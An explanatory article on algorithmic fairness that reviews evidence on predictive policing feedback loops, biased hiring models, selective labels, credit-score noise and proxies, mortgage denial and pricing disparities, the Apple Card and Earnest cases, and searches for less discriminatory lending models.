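Place-based predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed one of the best-known products, PredPol, from a model of earthquake aftershocks. The forecast rate of crime in grid square n at time t is

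λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the square's usual crime rate, and the sum runs over its earlier recorded crimes, which happened at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the forecast by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. If officers discover more crimes wherever they patrol, those discoveries raise the forecast for the same square, and officers return to it.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated predictive policing in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived from census data and a national health survey, and compared the result with police records. Two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimated drug use was fairly even. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The neighbourhoods it selected would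 have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

A second simulation added 20 percent to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent a patrol and fed the new totals back into the algorithm. The forecasts for the targeted squares exceeded those for other squares by a growing margin. However, the 20 percent was an assumption, and no police department had used the forecasts.

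PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, responded in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company did not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Other critics pointed out that people do not always use drugs at home. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by HRDAG, the human rights group where she worked, that about 65 percent of the records concerned possession, so home addresses were a reasonable guide. More importantly, the loop does not depend on the estimate of drug use, because even records that start out representative become unrepresentative if police find extra crime wherever the software sends them.

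Using crime reports from residents should weaken the feedback loop, since a burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) shows in a mathematical model that such reports reduce the feedback but do not eliminate it. A department can eliminate it by adjusting the data it feeds into the software, without changing the algorithm.

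Evidence from real deployments came in 2021, after the technology site Gizmodo found PredPol forecasts on an unsecured server. Gizmodo and The Markup (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million forecasts made for 38 US police agencies between February 2018 and January 2021. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in 27 they had a larger share of low-income households. Some departments were forecasting drug crime after all, including Piscataway, New Jersey, which received nearly 9,600 such forecasts. MacDonald said that agencies decide how to use the software.

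These are raw disparities. MacDonald attributed them to residents of the targeted areas reporting more crime. The reporters could not check how often the forecasts came true. They also found little sign of a feedback loop. Arrest records from 11 departments showed no strong link between forecasts and arrests, and in Plainfield, New Jersey, officers responded to less than 2 percent of forecasts, according to the records.

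People also disagree about whether extra patrols are a burden or a service. The Markup describes a 2018 study, led by one of PredPol's founders, which estimated that the software would have brought Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The researchers found an adjustment that reduced the disparity but also made the software less accurate. The company did not adopt it, saying it would leave the neighbourhoods with the most victims less protected.

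The best test of whether the software changes arrests is a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, which ran from November 2011 to January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed the trial's arrest records in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop PredPol. Each day that a division took part, its officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 by 500 feet. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the others, but the officers did not know which had done so. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

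The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and comparison days, and total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days. In the Southwest division, for example, they rose from 102 to 208. But the algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, and arrests per crime were unchanged in two divisions and lower in the third.

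This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more racially unequal than the analysts' maps did. It is weaker evidence on whether either method was fair, since both could have sent officers into a pattern of biased arrests, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because crimes recorded on analyst days and algorithm days went into the same police records. The number of arrests inside the boxes was also small. In Southwest, the Black share of those arrests was 70 percent on analyst days and 76 percent on algorithm days, a difference that chance could explain.

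The Oakland and Los Angeles results are compatible because drug arrests depend heavily on where officers look, while reports of burglary and car theft come mostly from victims. Brantingham and his co-authors say that pessimism may be warranted if a department forecasts arrests or crimes that leave officers more discretion.

### Past hiring decisions as labels

Hiring records have a similar weakness because they reflect an employer's earlier choices. The best-known example is an experimental Amazon tool designed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. According to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project, a team began building the tool in 2014. Its models used patterns in résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

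By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon's engineers made the programs neutral to the particular terms they had found, but the records were unchanged, so the models could still pick up other wording that distinguished men from women. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company gave up on the tool by early 2017 because it could not rule this out. Another reason was that the tool was returning results almost at random, according to Arab News' version of the Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret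 AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The case illustrates how a model can reproduce a skewed record, but it is an account by insiders of an experiment and does not measure any disparity in who got jobs.

Training a model on current staff, as the hiring-test vendor pymetrics does, carries the same risk. Collecting newer records may not help, because an employer learns only about the people it selects. If a model gives low scores to applicants from an unfamiliar background, the employer rarely interviews them and so rarely finds out whether the scores were wrong.

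Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested a remedy for this problem using applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They built two models to choose applicants for a first interview. Both estimated the chance that the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed them. The standard model chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The exploring model added a bonus to each estimate before ranking applicants, with larger bonuses for more uncertain estimates.

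Suppose two applicants each have a predicted hiring chance of 20 percent, one based on 1,000 similar people and the other on 20. The standard errors are about 1.3 and 8.9 percentage points. Adding a bonus of two standard errors raises the estimates to 22.5 and 38 percent, so the exploring model ranks the second applicant higher. Whatever the outcome, the employer learns more from interviewing the second applicant than the first.

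| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected for interview | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those selected whom the company would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The standard model more than halved the Black and Hispanic share, while the exploring model more than doubled it. Both selected more women than the recruiters did. The exploring model's hiring rate was five points below the standard model's but still well above the recruiters'. A version of the exploring model without race, ethnicity or gender as inputs also selected more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

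The hiring rates for the models are estimates, because the company had interviewed only some of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues inferred the other outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. These estimates would be misleading if screeners had spotted qualities that the data missed. The company assigned résumés to screeners at random, so the researchers could check for this by comparing applicants passed by strict and lenient screeners. Those passed by strict screeners did no better, which suggests that the screeners had little such insight.

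A harder problem is that the label is still the company's own hiring decision. If its interviewers undervalued some groups, both models would have learned from those judgments. Li and her colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of employees, and the two models' scores matched these better than the scores of a model trained to imitate the recruiters. That is reassuring, but the comparison covers only people the company had chosen to hire.

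### Missing outcomes

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for cases where a decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. A lender, for example, learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved. The lender could compare error rates among those applicants alone, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls this approach naive. It can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a court that denies bail to people who would not have reoffended, so that its worst mistakes are missing from the accuracy figures.

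A lender can calculate a range for the default rate among all its applicants, including those it rejected. Suppose it approves 60 of 100 similar applicants and 6 of them default. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 rejected applicants might have defaulted, so the default rate for the whole group lies between 6 and 46 percent. To narrow such ranges, Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assumes a limit on how far the odds of the event can differ between seen and unseen cases with the same characteristics. If the odds of default for rejected applicants are between half and twice those for approved ones, their default rate is between 5.3 and 18.2 percent, and the rate for the whole group is between about 8 and 13 percent. The limit has to come from outside the lender's own records, and more records of the same kind would not test it.

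### Thin credit files

Even where outcomes are available, some people's records may contain too little information to predict their outcomes well. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem in the US mortgage market using anonymised credit files for 50 million people. To get around selective labels, they checked whether rejected mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years.

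Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default less accurately for disadvantaged applicants. Its AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. In their model of the mortgage market, the random error in the score had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

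Noise of this kind can hurt good borrowers even if the scores are right on average. A lender that knows a score is noisy should rely on it less and lean more on the average for similar applicants. If the spread of true creditworthiness in a group has a standard deviation of 1 and the score's error has a standard deviation of σ, the best weight on the score is

w = 1 ÷ (1 + σ²)

The weight is 0.8 when σ = 0.5 and falls to 0.45 when the error is 2.2 times as large (σ = 1.1). Suppose two applicants come from groups with the same average, and each scores 1 point above it. The lender estimates that the applicant with σ = 0.5 is 0.8 points above average and the one with σ = 1.1 is 0.45 points above. If the lender requires 0.6, only the applicant with the smaller error gets a loan.

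Blattner and Nelson tested whether better modelling would close the accuracy gap. They trained separate models for minority and low-income applicants, and in another test gave these groups more weight in the training data. Neither made much difference. The contents of the credit files mattered far more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Thin files, past defaults and a lack of variety in the types of loan together explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default, possibly because less stable incomes make a first default harder to predict.

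Blattner and Nelson estimated that making the scores equally precise would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by up to half. They also estimated that nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders had been wrong to reject even on business grounds. These estimates depend on their model of how lenders decide and on minority status inferred from names and addresses. But the mechanism is plausible, and it can sustain itself because someone who cannot get a loan does not build the credit history that would help with the next application.

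In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) are more optimistic about modelling. Their machine learning model predicted default better than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, largely because it handled poor data better, and these groups moved up in the rankings as a result. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a better model can improve predictions for people with thin credit files and still be more accurate for people with long ones.

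Lenders need more information to close the rest of the gap. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Blattner has suggested that they approve some applicants with relatively low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. This applies the idea behind Li, Raymond and Bergman's exploring model to lending, but with a greater risk to applicants. A borrower whose loan goes wrong is left with a debt and a default on file, which is worse than losing an afternoon to an unsuccessful interview.

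## Leaving out race and sex: proxies in lending

The oldest fairness rule for credit scoring is to leave out protected characteristics. Before the 1970s, American credit managers openly considered race and sex. Many assumed that women managed money badly or would earn less once they had children, and a woman typically needed a man to co-sign her application. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), lenders adopted statistical scoring partly to remove such biases, but still used data that reflected the same assumptions. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned racial discrimination in home loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred lenders from considering sex or marital status in any credit decision, and Congress soon added race, religion, national origin, age (with exceptions) and receipt of public assistance.

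In *Testing discrimination in practice*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use "blindness" for the idea that a model is fair if it leaves out race and sex. A blind model gives the same score to two applicants whose other details match, whatever their race or sex. It can still produce large disparities, because some of those details are proxies, which carry information about a protected characteristic that the model was not given. Neighbourhood is the best-known example. American housing is so segregated that a lender could exclude most Black applicants by refusing certain postcodes, without asking anyone's race.

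### How a blind model produces a disparity

Suppose that 70 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B have some feature in their credit files, such as a recently opened account. A lender approves 50 percent of applicants with the feature and 90 percent of those without it. With 100 applicants from each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with the feature | 70 | 20 |
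| – approved | 35 | 10 |
| Applicants without the feature | 30 | 80 |
| – approved | 27 | 72 |
| Approval rate | 62% | 82% |

The impact ratio is 0.62 ÷ 0.82, or 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule even though the model has no information about anyone's group. The 20-point gap is the product of two differences:

(0.70 − 0.20) × (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.20

If the lender gave the feature half as much influence on approvals, the gap would fall to 10 points.

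Whether the lender should do so depends on why the feature predicts default. If it makes any borrower more likely to default, the disparity reflects a real difference in risk. But a feature can also predict default across all applicants while revealing nothing about risk within either group. Suppose that 20 percent of group A and 5 percent of group B default, with or without the feature:

| | With the feature | Without the feature |
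|---|---|---|
| Group A defaults | 14 of 70 = 20% | 6 of 30 = 20% |
| Group B defaults | 1 of 20 = 5% | 4 of 80 = 5% |
| All defaults | 15 of 90 = 17% | 10 of 110 = 9% |

A model trained on these records without group membership would penalise the feature, because people who have it default almost twice as often. The feature is purely a stand-in for group. If developers added group as an input, the feature would no longer help the model predict default, but the model would then penalise group A directly, which is disparate treatment. A better solution is to find and measure the reason group A defaults more often, which is perhaps that its members have less in savings.

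Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, proposed a legal test based on this idea. Their example is a lender that asks which high school an applicant attended, which helps predict default because it indicates wealth. But among people with the same wealth, school may still be correlated with race, in which case using it would penalise some minority applicants for something other than their finances. Under the test, a lender could use a proxy only if its correlation with race disappeared after accounting for the underlying risk factor. Regulators might require lenders to prove this with their own data.

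Lenders have argued for a looser standard that accepts any input correlated with default. The feature in the second table would pass that standard but fail the one Bartlett and his colleagues propose. Their test is harder to apply, however, because someone has to measure wealth, or whatever else the proxy represents, for at least a sample of applicants.

### Mortgage denials

Researchers know more about mortgages than about other loans because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most lenders to report each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. For other consumer credit, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about these traits. The ban protects applicants from disparate treatment but makes it harder to check for disparities in a model that leaves them out.

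*How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021), written for the newsroom The Markup, analysed 2.4 million mortgage applications from 2019. All were for conventional mortgages, which the government does not insure, and came from people buying a home to live in. Lenders had long complained that studies of the public data left out applicants' debts and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The government had recently begun to publish both, and Martinez included them in a regression with 17 variables.

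After these adjustments, the odds of denial were 1.8 times as high for Black applicants as for white ones. The ratio was 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants. Martinez described Black applicants as 1.8 times "as likely" to be denied, but an odds ratio usually overstates the difference in likelihood. If a white applicant has a 10 percent chance of denial, odds 1.8 times as high correspond to a chance of about 17 percent, and a 50 percent chance would become about 64 percent.

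The Mortgage Bankers Association objected in its *MBA Statement on The Markup’s ‘Flawed Analysis’ of Mortgage Lending* that Martinez had no data on applicants' credit scores or credit histories. Lenders report the scores to the government, which withholds them from the public for privacy reasons. The gap was serious because, among applicants for the most common type of conventional mortgage, the median score of Black applicants was 35 points below that of white applicants. Lenders also cited credit history as a reason for 33 percent of their denials of Black applicants, compared with 21 percent for white applicants.

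The association also objected that Martinez had left out loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serve people with lower credit scores and small down payments. This objection was weaker, because about 75 percent of white applicants got those loans, compared with 65 percent of Black applicants.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), three economists at the Federal Reserve, had access to the missing scores. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* uses the confidential version of the same government data for 2018 and 2019, with nearly 9 million applications for home purchases and refinancing. The economists also knew what underwriting software had recommended for each application. Most lenders run applications through a program from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA, the government-backed bodies that buy or insure most American mortgages. These programs are not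 allowed to use race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. Lenders can overrule the recommendation.

Lenders denied 18 percent of Black applicants and 8 percent of white applicants, a gap of about 9 percentage points before rounding. If they had followed the software, the gap would still have been about 9 points. Leaving race and neighbourhood out of the software therefore did little to equalise results, because Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average and tended to have more debt relative to their income.

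Bhutta and his colleagues then compared increasingly similar applicants:

| Applicants compared | Black–white gap in denials | Hispanic–white gap in denials |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also similar in credit score, debts, loan, income, lender, county and month | 2 points | 1 point |

Bhutta and colleagues call the gaps in the last row "excess denials". The gap for Asian applicants was 1.4 points. When they published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025, they again reported excess denials of 1 to 2 points. A well-known study of Boston lenders in 1990 found a gap of about 8 points after similarly detailed adjustments.

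The 2-point gap is also much smaller than Martinez's estimate. If comparable white applicants had a 16 percent chance of denial, a 2-point gap would mean an 18 percent chance for Black applicants, while Martinez's estimate of 1.8 times the odds would mean about 26 percent. The two studies used different samples, but credit scores probably explain much of the difference in their estimates.

Some of the remaining 2 points may also reflect financial differences that the data do not include, such as savings. Bhutta and his colleagues tested this by comparing the software's recommendations for applicants with similar recorded finances. The software was still 1.5 points less likely to recommend approval for Black applicants. Since it had no information about race, other differences between the applicants must have caused this gap. For Hispanic and Asian applicants, the gap was close to zero.

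They also ranked the 100 largest lenders by how strictly each treated white applicants. The strictest lenders had the most excess denials of minority applicants, while the most lenient had almost none. One would expect this pattern if strict lenders set higher standards for everyone, such as for savings, and minority applicants met those standards less often. It does not rule out discrimination, because strict lenders might also enforce their standards more harshly against minority applicants. However, strict lenders' borrowers missed fewer payments than other lenders' borrowers with similar recorded finances, so the extra standards do seem to have measured risk.

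The 2-point figure is an average, so it could include lenders that treat everyone alike and a few that discriminate seriously. At least 85 of the 100 lenders had some excess denials for each minority group, and at least ten had 4 points or more. Lenders were also more likely to overrule the software to reject minority applicants than white ones, and more likely to overrule it to approve white applicants than minority ones.

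### What the controls can hide

Credit scores, debts and the other controls account for about 7 points of the 9-point gap between Black and white applicants. Disparate treatment by loan underwriters is therefore unlikely to cause most of the gap, but the 7 points could still be unfair.

Credit scores may reflect earlier discrimination, for example against someone who lost a job because of race and then missed payments. Blattner and Nelson found that the scores are also less accurate for people with thin credit files. Bhutta and his colleagues acknowledge both problems and limit their conclusions to disparate treatment by mortgage lenders.

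Controlling for the lender can hide a disparity too. Suppose one lender rejects 30 percent of its applicants and another rejects 10 percent, and neither treats any group differently. If 60 percent of Black applicants but only 20 percent of white applicants go to the strict lender, the overall denial rate is 22 percent for Black applicants and 14 percent for white applicants, yet a comparison within each lender shows no gap. That comparison is right for an investigator who suspects a particular lender of disparate treatment, but it would mislead a government that wanted to know whether Black families had equal access to mortgages.

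The study did not cover disparate impact, so it did not examine whether each standard was justified. The standards that lenders add to the software's may be hard to defend when the government bears most of the cost of a default. Strict lenders' lower rate of missed payments supports their case, but a court would also ask whether a standard with a smaller disparity would have worked as well.

Paperwork is another possible source of unequal treatment. Lenders often attributed excess denials, especially of Asian and Hispanic applicants, to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Bhutta and his colleagues also found evidence from a survey of borrowers that lenders gave minority customers poorer service. An application might therefore be incomplete because a loan officer gave the applicant less help. But the economists found no clear sign that lenders discouraged minority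 borrowers from applying or understated their incomes.

### Interest rates

People who get a mortgage can still pay too much for it. Bartlett and his colleagues studied prices without needing to know everything about a borrower's risk. When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac guarantees a loan, it takes on the risk of default and charges the lender a fee from a published grid, based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. The lender therefore pays the same for credit risk on any two borrowers in the same cell of the grid. If the lender charges them different interest rates, the reason must be something other than credit risk, such as a higher profit margin.

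The 2019 working paper "Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era" estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more in interest than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing, a total of $765 million a year. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 of them on a $200,000 loan cost about $158 a year. At "fintech" lenders, which take applications mainly online, the gaps were 5.3 and 2 basis points. Based on these gaps, the paper reported that algorithms discriminated 40 percent less than lenders who met borrowers face to face.

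The published article, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022), is less favourable to the algorithms. It puts the cost at more than $450 million a year. Fintech lenders had gaps similar to those of other lenders on mortgages backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller gaps only on some FHA loans. Anyone who cites the 40 percent figure as evidence that software reduces price discrimination is citing a result that the published article does not repeat.

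A lender can charge minority borrowers more without using race. Its software might raise prices for people who seem unlikely to compare offers, or in areas with few competing lenders, and both could be proxies for race. Bartlett and his colleagues found larger price gaps in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They argue that such pricing has no valid defence against a disparate impact claim, because courts accept assessing credit risk as a business necessity but not seeking a higher margin.

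The size of the gap is less certain. Using data from 2018 and 2019, Bhutta and his colleagues found that Black borrowers paid only 1 basis point more and Hispanic borrowers 2, or about $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Unexplained differences in upfront fees added $40 and $80, respectively. Both estimates could be right for their own years, since Bartlett's team found that price gaps were shrinking between 2009 and 2015.

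The two teams also disagree about denials. In their working paper, Bartlett and his colleagues found that fintech lenders did not discriminate when approving loans, while traditional lenders did. Bhutta and his colleagues found that excess denials were, if anything, higher at fintech lenders. Bhutta's result deserves more weight because Bartlett's team had to use substitutes for some of the information that lenders consider. Bhutta's result also weakens the case that biased loan officers cause most of the remaining gap, since fintech lenders rely less on human judgment.

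### Who gains from machine learning

Lenders increasingly use machine learning models, which can find more complicated patterns than traditional credit scores can. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared the two by using each to predict default on US mortgages. Switching to machine learning was less likely to lower the predicted risk for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for others.

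They considered two possible causes, triangulation and flexibility. In triangulation, a model combines permitted inputs into a proxy for the excluded characteristic. Flexibility is the ability to fit a relationship more closely.

A more flexible model can widen a racial disparity even if it has learned nothing about race. Suppose three equal-sized income bands have default rates of 21, 6 and 3 percent, from poorest to richest. A traditional model that fits a straight line predicts 19, 10 and 1 percent. A flexible model predicts the true rates, so its estimates are 4 percentage points lower for the middle band and 2 points higher for the other two. If white borrowers are mostly in the middle band and Black borrowers mostly in the poorest, white borrowers gain and Black borrowers lose, although the predictions are more accurate for everyone.

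Fuster and his colleagues attributed most of the increase in disparities to the model's flexibility. If they are right, banning more proxies would not prevent most of the increase. Lenders would have to weigh accuracy against disparities directly, or search for a less discriminatory model among those about equally accurate.

Machine learning can also affect loan approvals and interest rates differently. In a VoxEU column, Fuster and his colleagues predicted that it would help disadvantaged groups get mortgages but make interest rates more unequal among those approved. They based this on a model of how lenders would respond to better predictions, not on observations of what lenders did. Their results are reasonably consistent with Albanesi and Vamossy's finding that machine learning helped many disadvantaged borrowers. Lenders can use a model to identify more good borrowers in a disadvantaged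 group and still charge others in that group more.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share ownership of what they earn. A co-founder of Apple replied that something similar had happened to him and his wife. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the card's credit decisions, reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'. By then the case had become a popular example of a biased algorithm.

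During an investigation that lasted more than a year, the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed thousands of pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the department found no evidence of unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact.

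The spouses who complained typically had different credit scores and borrowing histories. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. In others, one had several cards and a line of credit while the other had a single card. Lenders assess each applicant's own credit record, so a joint bank account does not entitle a couple to equal limits. Many card issuers avoid the problem by letting a customer add a spouse to an existing account, but Apple Card did not allow this at the time.

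This is much better evidence than a few tweets, and it makes deliberate discrimination by sex unlikely. But it has the same limitation as the mortgage studies. If couples more often put a mortgage in the husband's name, women will have shorter credit histories and may receive lower limits. Comparing men and women with equivalent histories would leave out this difference. The department warned that its finding did not show that women had equal access to credit, and it called for stronger laws on credit scoring and discrimination.

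It was more critical of how Goldman Sachs had treated its customers. The bank could give the department reasons for every disputed decision, such as income, existing debt and missed payments, but it had not given those reasons to the customers. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but the customers with low limits had been approved. They also had to wait six months to ask for a higher limit, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints.

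### Earnest and the school default rate

New York examined the overall results of a lender's decisions, while Massachusetts focused on particular inputs and rules in its case against Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. The two sides settled in 2025, and the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* contains the allegations and the terms. Earnest denied breaking the law and admitted nothing, and no court ruled on the evidence.

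The main proxy in the case was the cohort default rate, a US Department of Education figure for the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model gave each applicant a subscore based on the default rate at the applicant's college. A higher total score meant a better interest rate. The attorney general alleged that using the cohort default rate made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms.

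The cohort default rate resembles the high school in Bartlett's example. It may well predict default, since graduates of some colleges earn less than graduates of others. But Earnest could also look at an applicant's own income and debts. Someone with a good salary and a clean record could still lose points because former classmates had defaulted. Earnest might have defended the input by trying to show that it improved predictions after accounting for each applicant's own finances. The settlement did not resolve whether it did, and the allegations do not give the size of the disparity.

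Under the second rule, which needed no statistical model, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who were neither US citizens nor permanent residents (green card holders), before considering whether they could repay. The rule was in place until June 2023. The attorney general alleged that it created a risk of discrimination based on national origin.

The case also covered Earnest's underwriters, who until 2018 could overrule the model's decisions and interest rates with no written policy on when to do so. They might, for example, give better terms to someone who worked at a top law firm. The state alleged that Earnest then designed its model for new student loans partly to reproduce earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the company was using its own past judgments as labels, much as Amazon did with its résumés.

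Applicants would have had trouble discovering any of this. When staff rejected an application, they chose the reasons from a menu that at times left out educational factors such as the cohort default rate, and if the true reason was missing, they picked another. The attorney general alleged that the resulting notices broke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the federal rule that implements it, Regulation B, which regulators changed in 2026.

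New York had found that Goldman Sachs had a programme for checking its lending model for disparate impact, whereas Massachusetts alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for it. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to test its underwriting models every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest will no longer use the cohort default rate or the immigration rule.

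The settlement also requires Earnest to keep a record of each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and, for approved loans, any later default. With those records, an examiner could check whether a disputed input helps predict default among borrowers with similar finances. The examiner would still have to estimate applicants' race, usually from their names and addresses, to find out which racial groups the input affects most.

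## Searching for a less discriminatory lending model

Earnest agreed to stop using one input, the cohort default rate. A lender that wants a smaller disparity can also look for a different model, because it can usually build many that predict default about equally well but approve different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. It arises partly because training involves chance, so a developer who retrains a model on a different random sample of the same records gets a slightly different model each time.

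Suppose a lender compares two models on 100 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 70 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 80 would.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicants approved | 55 | 65 |
| Group B applicants approved | 85 | 75 |
| Approved applicants who default | 15 | 15 |
| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | 25 | 25 |
| Impact ratio | 0.65 | 0.87 |

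The lender would make 140 loans and have 15 defaults with either model. If it tested only Model 1, it would find a large disparity and might conclude that accurate predictions were impossible without it.

In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and her co-authors argue that a lender can hardly call a model necessary if it could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity through reasonable effort. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff normally has to produce the alternative, but the lender has the data and controls the training. Black and her co-authors therefore want the law to require a reasonable search from companies that develop or deploy such models.

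### How a search works

The lender first trains many candidate models, varying the inputs, the settings or the random sample. It measures each candidate's accuracy and impact ratio on records that it did not use for training, and plots one against the other. It then decides how much accuracy it is willing to lose, and picks the model with the highest impact ratio among those that are accurate enough. The results might look like this, with accuracy measured by AUC:

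| | AUC | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.780 | 0.76 |
| Candidate 1 | 0.779 | 0.80 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.776 | 0.87 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.771 | 0.85 |
| Candidate 4 | 0.755 | 0.93 |

Candidate 2 beats candidate 3 on both measures, so candidate 3 can be ruled out. A lender that accepts no loss of accuracy keeps its current model. One that accepts a loss of 0.005 chooses candidate 2, and one that accepts 0.03 chooses candidate 4.

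Few lenders search widely for a less discriminatory model. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how American lenders test their models. Most described removing one input at a time and retraining. This has little effect on a complex model, which can often recover the same information from its other inputs. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and accepted a 1 or 2 percent loss in performance.

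Critics of a duty to search object that the search has no natural end, since the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stopping rule. The lender decides how much each unit of reduction in disparity is worth, and stops when the reduction it can expect from one more model is worth less than the cost of training that model. The lender can use the models it has already trained to calculate an upper limit on the expected reduction, and could show that limit to a court.

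In tests on public credit and housing data, retraining soon brought little further improvement. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. But these findings apply only to repeating one training procedure. The lender could still try new inputs or, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes for mortgages, other types of model. The lender also decides how much reducing disparities is worth, so one that cares little about them can justify stopping early.

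### Gains that may not last

The model with the smallest disparity in a test may rank first partly by luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 10 percentage points in approval rates, and the test measures each gap with an independent random error of about 1 point. The smallest measured gap will be about 7.5 points on average, but that model's gap among new applicants will still be 10 points.

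Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested whether a model chosen for its small disparity on one set of data also has a small disparity on another. They trained 10,000 versions of each of several standard models on two public datasets. They then repeatedly drew 100 versions at random, chose the one with the smallest disparity on one part of the data, and measured its disparity on another part.

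In the larger dataset, where the task was to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the gains persisted, and the chosen models had disparities 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate's. Some also made more useful predictions, while others made slightly less useful ones. In the smaller dataset, which covered credit in Germany, the disparity was already tiny and the search did not reduce it significantly.

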